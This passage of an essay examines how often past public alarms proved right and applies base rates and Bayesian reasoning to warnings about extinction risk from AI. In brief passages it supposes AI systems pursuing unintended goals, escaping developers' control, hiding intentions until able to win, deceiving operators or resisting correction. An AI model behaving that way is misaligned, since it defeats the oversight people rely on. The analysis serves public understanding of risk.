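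The 31 cases were not a random sample, and nobody has checked the rest of the original 200 in the same way. Even if they had been random, chance alone would leave the true share of valid warnings anywhere between about 40% and 75%. Across all 200, the share could be anywhere from 9% (18 of 200), if all the others were false alarms, to about 94% (187 of 200), if all the others were valid. Neither extreme is likely, but the 58% describes Lawless's selection better than it describes alarms in general.

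Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true if no other health scares were already in the news. The amount of coverage made no difference. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest, so hype is not a good reason to dismiss a warning.

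Rachel Carson's warning about DDT had neither of the good signs. She wrote as a private citizen, and her book came out soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. She was right about the harm to birds of prey but exaggerated the danger of cancer, so whether she is an exception depends on which of her claims one counts.

The signs work for some cases outside Mazur's list. Two university chemists correctly warned about the ozone layer, and a campaign group gave the exaggerated estimate for Alar. But the signs fail for the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues at a London teaching hospital described 12 children in *The Lancet* and suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Their warning came in a research report from a recognised institution, but large studies later found no link.

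Mazur found his signs that a warning is true in the same 31 cases they are supposed to explain. With so few cases, a researcher who compares enough traits will find some that separate true warnings from false ones by chance. Mazur also relied on scientific opinion to decide which warnings had proved true, which may favour warnings that came from scientists.

### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

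In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, an EU body, Hansen and Tickner examined how often governments regulate a hazard that turns out not to exist. The work first appeared in a 2007 paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting, and identified 88. They then compared each accusation with scientific reviews, giving priority to those by international bodies such as the WHO.

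An accusation counted as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted on it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The term comes from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where high confidence starts at 67%.

| Category | Cases | Example |
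|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. American officials reduced the amount in bacon instead of banning them, which Hansen and Tickner reasonably call good management rather than overreaction.

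### The four survivors

The 1976 swine flu programme was one of the four false positives. Another was the response to saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban it, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that large doses form crystals in rats' urine, and these irritate the bladder until tumours grow. Most scientists now think this does not happen in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000. The label had correctly stated that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals, but it also warned that the product might be hazardous to the user's health.

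Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria in food. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring in animals that ate irradiated food. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the WHO concluded that food treated with ordinary doses was safe. By one American estimate, irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year, mainly by preventing illness. Hansen and Tickner limit their verdict to consumers because they did not find similar evidence that the workers who run the equipment are safe.

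Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop in 1970. Most farmers had planted hybrids with the same genetic weakness. Expecting another disaster, the Department of Agriculture arranged for farmers to plant extra maize in 1971, and the country ended up with a surplus. The blight did return that year, as Hansen and Tickner point out, but it did less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The danger was real but the department overestimated it, so this case fits Hansen and Tickner's second condition badly.

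### Did the definition decide the result?

Four cases out of 88 is less than 5%, and critics say the researchers' criteria made such a low figure likely. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that they called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values, or a reported statistical association as a proven cause. He also says they counted a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product. This seems to refer to Perrier, which recalled its mineral water in 1990 after tests found traces of benzene. Benzene causes cancer, but a trace in a bottle may add almost nothing to anyone's risk. The National Academies similarly say that real regulatory problems are seldom black and white and often involve differences of degree.

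The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of much environmental regulation, complains on Cambridge Network that "high confidence" is subjective. The threshold also has a large effect on how many false positives a researcher finds. If the evidence gives each of 100 regulated products a 60% chance of being harmless, about 60 of them are harmless. But none reaches the 67% threshold, so a researcher using this definition would find no false positives.

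Hansen and Tickner have good answers to some of these objections. They were studying excessive regulation, so it made sense to leave out alarms that governments had rejected. They required evidence of safety because critics often mistake a lack of evidence of harm for proof that something is harmless. They also accepted that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and published the full list for others to check.

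Their definition is much less suitable for judging public alarms, which can do harm even when they don't lead to regulation. Health agencies kept recommending the MMR vaccine throughout the scare, so the scare does not count as a false positive. But many parents stopped trusting the vaccine, and the share of two-year-olds in England who had received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04.

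The evidence also does not support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, because they did not count false negatives by the same method. The agency's first volume on the subject contained 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, and its editors chose warnings that governments ignored. One was mad cow disease, which is among the undecided cases on the 2013 list.

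### The same cases under different definitions

The next table sorts ten alarms in three ways. The second column gives Hansen and Tickner's category. The third gives the category each alarm would have without their requirement that regulators acted, and the fourth shows only whether the main claim was exaggerated or unfounded.

| Alarm | Hansen and Tickner | False positive if regulation is not required? | Main claim exaggerated or unfounded? |
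|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin causes cancer in people | False positive | Yes | Yes |
| Corn blight will ruin the 1971 crop | False positive | Yes | Yes |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | Not regulated | Yes | Yes |
| Coffee causes pancreatic cancer | Not regulated | Yes | Yes |
| Computer screens cause birth defects | Only some risks considered | No | Yes |
| Alar is a serious cancer risk to children | Trade-off | No | Yes |
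| Bt maize pollen threatens the monarch | Undecided | No | Yes |
| Acid rain kills fish in sensitive lakes | Real risk | No | No |
| CFCs destroy the ozone layer | Real risk | No | No |
| Second-hand smoke causes lung cancer | Real risk | No | No |
| **False alarms** | **2 of 10** | **4 of 10** | **7 of 10** |

These ten examples were hand-picked, so their 70% rate can't be treated as typical. But the false-alarm rate for the full list also rises if more of its cases are counted as false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms out of 88, or 17%. If half of the 32 undecided risks also proved harmless, there would be 31, or 35%.

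### Collections that start from the answer

Aaron Wildavsky, one of the acid rain sceptics, examined some of the same alarms in *But Is It True?* (1995) and judged most of them false or unproven. Hansen and Tickner reviewed seven of his cases and found no false positives. They classed five as real risks, including acid rain and global warming.

Hansen and Tickner disagree even more with *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), which Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon wrote for the American Council on Science and Health, a group that has taken donations from food and chemical companies. The review covers scares that had received wide attention and had run their course. Hansen and Tickner credit 28 of their cases to it and accept only two of them, saccharin and irradiation, as false positives. They disagree partly because Lieberman and Kwon also call a scare "unfounded"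 when somebody exaggerated a very small risk.

Other writers have collected only warnings that proved correct. In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy, two former members of the White House National Security Council staff, describe experts who correctly predicted disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima accident but were ignored. They then use these cases to judge present-day warnings. In a review, Bayesian Investor (2018) thought they had chosen the warnings well but had failed to explain how.

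A book that collects only correct warnings, or only unfounded scares, can show how alarms turn out right or wrong but not how often, because its cases were chosen by outcome. Such books are also poor guides to what distinguishes true warnings from false ones. Even if every ignored expert in a book of correct warnings was persistent and had good data, readers still do not know how many persistent experts with good data were wrong.

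### Warnings that never reach a list

Even an impartial collector of past alarms has to start with the ones people remember. In the 1980s, several groups of women who had worked at computer screens while pregnant had an unusual number of babies with birth defects. The Washington Times (2004) reports that large studies later found no link and the US Centers for Disease Control attributed the clusters to chance.

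Such clusters are bound to occur by chance. About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect. In an office with ten pregnancies, the chance that three or more of the babies are affected is about 0.28%. Among 10,000 such offices, about 28 will have a cluster like this by chance. Those 28 may make the news, while the rest will not, so a list based on news stories includes many coincidences.

Successful warnings can disappear from the record for the opposite reason. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide because she was not satisfied it was safe. Her decision is famous because the drug injured thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. If every country had refused, few people would know the drug's name. Drug companies regularly abandon compounds after worrying animal tests, and nobody adds those warnings to a list of alarms. A review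 in the library journal *Choice*, which the publisher of Mazur's book quotes, noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped and later proved true.

These omissions can make the share of sound warnings look too high or too low. Suppose there are 100 sound warnings and 100 mistaken ones, a true share of 50%. Officials act quietly on 60 of the sound ones, so only 40 become controversies. If scientists quickly refute 20 of the mistaken ones, the other 80 become controversies, and someone who collects these controversies will find that 40 out of 120 warnings, or 33%, were right. If scientists quickly refute 80 of the mistaken ones, the collector will find that 40 out of 60, or 67%, were right.

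Scientists gain evidence over time, but hindsight can distort how people remember a warning. A person who already knows that it came true may remember its source as more respectable, or its main claim as more modest, than it seemed at the time. Experts also still disagree about which alarms were false. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for the view that the alarms over MSG and mercury in fish were false, but class both as real risks. Reversing two of Mazur's verdicts would raise his share of valid warnings from 58% to 65%.

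### How to use the numbers

Mazur's count is the best of these starting points, because Lawless chose the cases before most of the outcomes were known. It is good evidence that public alarms are neither nearly always false nor nearly always right. For an American health controversy large enough to reach the national news, a reasonable first guess is that the warning has roughly even odds of being right. Hansen and Tickner's 5% is the share of alleged overreactions that met their definition, not the share of warnings that were wrong, so it can't be used to estimate these odds.

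Specific evidence soon matters more than the base rate. Suppose one person starts with Mazur's 58% as the probability that a hazard is real, and another starts with 20% from a different list. A new study then finds a result that is ten times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, their estimates rise to 93% and 71%. If the result is 100 times as likely, they rise to 99% and 96%, and the choice of list hardly matters. The choice matters most for a new kind of hazard that nobody has studied, but that is also when it is least clear which list applies.

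## What the record can and cannot say about AI risk

The gravest warning about artificial intelligence has no obvious match in any list of past alarms. Some researchers fear that companies will build AI systems far more capable than people, that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that humanity will lose control of its future or die out. Nobody can count victims of this or run a trial, so sceptics look to earlier technologies that people expected to end civilisation.

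### The case from past false alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) starts his history of alarms after the First World War, when prominent people declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller also includes later alarms about Japan, China and terrorism, and thinks alarmists turned to AI when those subsided. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds failed predictions of famine and overpopulation, and treats the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of scares, "all of which have proven to be wrong".

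A list like this proves little, because its author chose the examples. Someone else could list tobacco, leaded petrol and asbestos, where people worried too little. The word "all" is also wrong unless the series leaves out the ozone layer and mad cow disease.

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium, makes a better argument. He thinks Western societies have had a large appetite for stories of technological doom since 1918. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would be fatal if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then use much looser assumptions to write vivid scenarios in which it happens within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these scenarios without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor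 thinks the unjustified step is always from saying that a disaster is possible in principle to saying that it will happen soon.

If he is right, many clever people's fear of AI is weak evidence of danger, because they might be just as frightened if there were none. He doesn't claim this settles the matter. He accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918 and that each prediction needs to be judged on its merits.

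His list of failed apocalypses is weakened by including industrial pollution. He says industry proved able to clean it up, and mentions acid rain and the replacement of CFCs, but he also notes that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory. Severe ozone loss was an averted disaster. He could reply that these problems never threatened civilisation, which is true of acid rain but less clearly true of losing two thirds of the world's ozone.

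### Being 90% right

Mueller also complains that today's warners are more careful than Morgenthau was. Some put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at 10%. If people are still here in ten years, he writes, these warners can claim to have been "90 percent right".

He is right that survival could hardly embarrass such a forecast. Suppose an observer is undecided between a warner who says 10% and a sceptic who says 0.1%. After a decade without extinction, the observer should still give the warner a 47% chance of being right:

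0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47

But humanity's survival gives the sceptic almost as little support. Both sides could test their views better by predicting events short of extinction. For example, they could predict how often AI systems will evade their operators' controls in ordinary use. Those events may happen often enough to count, and the counts could show either side to be wrong.

### Are the comparisons fair?

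People who take the danger seriously reply that few earlier scares involved a field's own leading scientists warning of human extinction. Victorian doctors speculated that railway travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several deaths, but neither group feared human extinction. In 2008 a lawsuit alleged that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, and physicists explained why it would not. Those who warn of extinction from AI include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did as much as anyone to develop the technology.

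Sceptics can answer that experts have predicted doom before. The physicist Leo Szilard warned in 1950 that "cobalt bombs" could spread deadly fallout around the world, and scientists warned in the 1980s that smoke from a nuclear war could block the sun and cause worldwide famine. Landau-Taylor thinks both arguments were poor, though nobody has tested either at full scale. Sceptics can also say that knowing how to build an AI system does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, and that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it. These are good reasons to give the experts' estimates less weight, but the estimates still deserve more weight than the fears of railway passengers.

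Y2K is the most popular comparison for AI risk, and people use it to make opposite points. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) likens the AI scare to Y2K, while *Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s* (Pethokoukis, 2026) treats the Y2K repairs as a model for defending against AI. The engineers who made those repairs had a fixed deadline and a method they knew would work. Nobody has an equally reliable way to ensure that an AI system more capable than its makers does what they intend.

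Sceptics answer that the lack of a repair makes a danger worse if it is real, but no more likely to be real. The lack of a deadline may also help. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI changes the world only as people turn new methods into products and others adopt them, and that each stage can happen only so fast. If so, people could fix many problems as they appeared. This argument is persuasive for harms from ordinary use, but less so for a system that escapes its developers' control before anyone sells it.

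The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) observes in *New Initials, Old Issues* that people imagining AI's hazards tend to focus on the most disastrous ones. They did the same with Y2K. Society did not collapse, but a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for months.

### Survivors and their records

Another reply is that nobody would survive human extinction to record it. If 1,000 worlds each invented ten dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 349 worlds would survive. Historians in all of them would find that no technology had ever caused extinction. If the risk were only 0.1% per technology, about 990 worlds would survive, and their historians would find the same clean record.

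Sceptics can answer that survivors do see smaller disasters. Suppose each technology in the dangerous worlds also had a 30% chance of killing a tenth of humanity without ending it. Among the survivors, each technology would then have had a one in three chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of getting through all ten without one is

(2/3)^10 ≈ 1.7%

No technology has killed a tenth of humanity at once, and even the Second World War killed only about 3%. This is good evidence that we don't live in a world where technologies cause disasters on that scale. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a system able to hide its intentions until it could win might not cause smaller disasters first.

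### What a poor record does to a warning

Landau-Taylor's argument is, in effect, that the alarm often sounds when there is no danger. Suppose the chance that a danger is real is 5% before anyone speaks. A nervous warner speaks up 90% of the time when a danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not. After this person's warning, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

If the warner speaks up only 10% of the time when there is no danger, the same warning raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 32%, so a good record matters a great deal. A useless warning leaves the chance at 5% rather than reducing it to zero. A warning lowers the chance only if the warner speaks up more often when there is no danger than when there is.

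Additional warners strengthen the evidence only if they think independently. Five nervous warners who had each studied the question separately would raise the chance from 5% to about 29%. If four of them were repeating the first, they would raise it only to 7%, the same as one warner alone. Many people who fear AI have read the same few books and essays, so a long list of signatures is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

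### Where to start

The 5% was an invented figure, and people disagree about what the starting figure for AI should be. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff calculated the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI that different reference classes would imply. He calls the exercise rough, and his starting estimates for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives his averages for three classes over 50 years and shows how a warning from each of the two kinds of warner would change them.

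| Reference class | Starting estimate | After the nervous warner | After the careful warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.008% | 0.05% |
| Threatening past inventions | 3.9% | 6% | 27% |
| Arrival of a newly superior species | 6.7% | 10% | 39% |

The choice of class moves the answer far more than the quality of the warner does. Choices within a class matter too. No invention has caused extinction, so the figure for past inventions depends on an assumption about what to believe before seeing any evidence. With the assumption Freitas-Groff used, the estimate after n harmless inventions is

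0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven inventions gives a risk of about 6%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. Someone who counts nuclear weapons as one invention will get a higher estimate than someone who counts each new type of bomb.

The figure for species depends just as much on which species are counted. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached their habitats. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and the other seven have not caused extinctions as far as Freitas-Groff knows. Dividing that half by eight gives about 6%, and dividing it by the 450 or so primate species gives 0.1%.

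Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can keep answering with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that people can at least see which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as a remote fantasy, but that most of the comparisons do not support a greater than 50% chance of extinction. That is a fair reading of the upper figures, though someone who accepts only the asteroid comparison could still call the risk remote.

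### AI's own alarms

AI has only a short record of past warnings. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might use it for spam and fake news. Journalists called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Little harm followed, so the fear of GPT-2 itself was exaggerated and the delay had not averted a disaster. The broader warning that such programs would make deceptive text easy to produce proved correct with later models, which scammers now use routinely.

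In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The laboratories did not pause, and they have since released much more powerful systems without a catastrophe. Because they did not heed the warning, the lack of a catastrophe is strong evidence against any claim that the next few models would be fatal. But neither text made that claim or gave a date, so their main warning is unresolved, as is the one about mass unemployment.

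Before the many national elections of 2024, commentators warned that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) would mislead voters on a huge scale. In January, a fake call in President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in their primary, but such cases were rare. Meta, which owns Facebook, said AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and nobody can rule out small effects on close races, but the warning was exaggerated for 2024. Fake video has since become cheaper and more convincing, so later elections should be judged separately.

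The warning about AI with the most evidence is that it would find software flaws faster than people could repair them. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Attackers may not yet have exploited some of the newest flaws, so the 2026 figure could rise.

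Then, between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email failed for hundreds of millions of users, American aviation officials halted every flight in the country, and several banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that most of the failures were upgrades or fixes gone wrong, and that every affected organisation denied that hackers were the root cause. Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

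The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, also mainly blames rushed repairs, but he mentions analysts who doubt that there were more failures than usual. They think reporters may have become quicker to notice failures. Counting failures by the same method over several years could test this.

The claim that AI would find software flaws faster than people could fix them has proved correct so far. AI-assisted attackers have not crippled banks or power grids, perhaps partly because of the repairs, and whether they will is unresolved. Like the 1976 influenza vaccine, the repairs were a response to a possible danger and did harm of their own. Attackers exploit only about one recorded flaw in 70, so companies could test most repairs properly and rush only the most urgent ones, though they do not always know in advance which those are.

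### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Some opponents responded by attacking his character. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) thinks Coxon's scenario is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* he defended him against false claims that Coxon had been a junior employee and a political operative.

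Marcus also separated what Coxon knew from what he was guessing. About three years inside the two companies qualified Coxon to say what his colleagues believed, but not when humanity might end. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls AI doom a story that the industry has imposed. Companies may gain from seeming to have built something immensely powerful, but this motive does not explain why an employee would give up his job. Doing so is evidence of sincerity, though sincere people are often wrong.

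In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The distinction is useful because a person can reject Coxon's forecast and still want companies to test their products.

### Questions to ask of an AI warning

A listener can begin by asking what steps lead to the harm and which of them anyone has tested. Chemists could measure how chlorine destroys ozone, whereas grey goo required a machine that nobody knew how to build. Researchers can already test whether an AI system deceives its operators or resists correction, but not yet whether a future system could overcome all human opposition. AI's rapid progress on real freelance projects partly answers Landau-Taylor's doubts about "soon". It shows that capable systems are arriving quickly, but not that they will turn against people.

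A warning's source matters most when the person giving it has direct knowledge, as Coxon had of his colleagues' opinions. Mazur's signs are mixed for AI, because researchers have given many of the warnings, but they have done so while the news is full of other alarms.

A warning that gives a **date** can be proved wrong. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast runs out in 2043. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI that matches people at most mental work, although its authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032, as the Palladium essay notes. Critics should not call either forecast false before its date has passed, and the forecasters should say now what they would conclude if the predicted AI had not arrived by then.

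It also helps to look for **comparison cases**. Italy prepared less for Y2K than the United States did, so analysts can compare the two countries' outcomes, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave no unaffected country for comparison. Smaller claims are easier to test this way. Researchers can train the same model with and without a safeguard, and analysts can check whether firms that rushed their repairs in November suffered fewer attacks than firms that tested them first.

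It is safe to wait longer for such evidence when a decision can be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its website, but once it has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back. A warning about the published model therefore deserves attention sooner, even if the chatbot is equally likely to cause harm.

The last consideration is **what the response would sacrifice**. Even a 0.05% chance of extinction implies an expected loss of about 4 million lives in a population of 8 billion, which easily justifies careful testing before release. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution against any imagined disaster with enough deaths, so the probability needs to be supported by a mechanism that could cause the disaster. Stronger measures also need stronger evidence, because they can sacrifice more. A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice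 little, whereas a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would give up whatever medicines and discoveries it might have produced, and governments would have to enforce it against each other.
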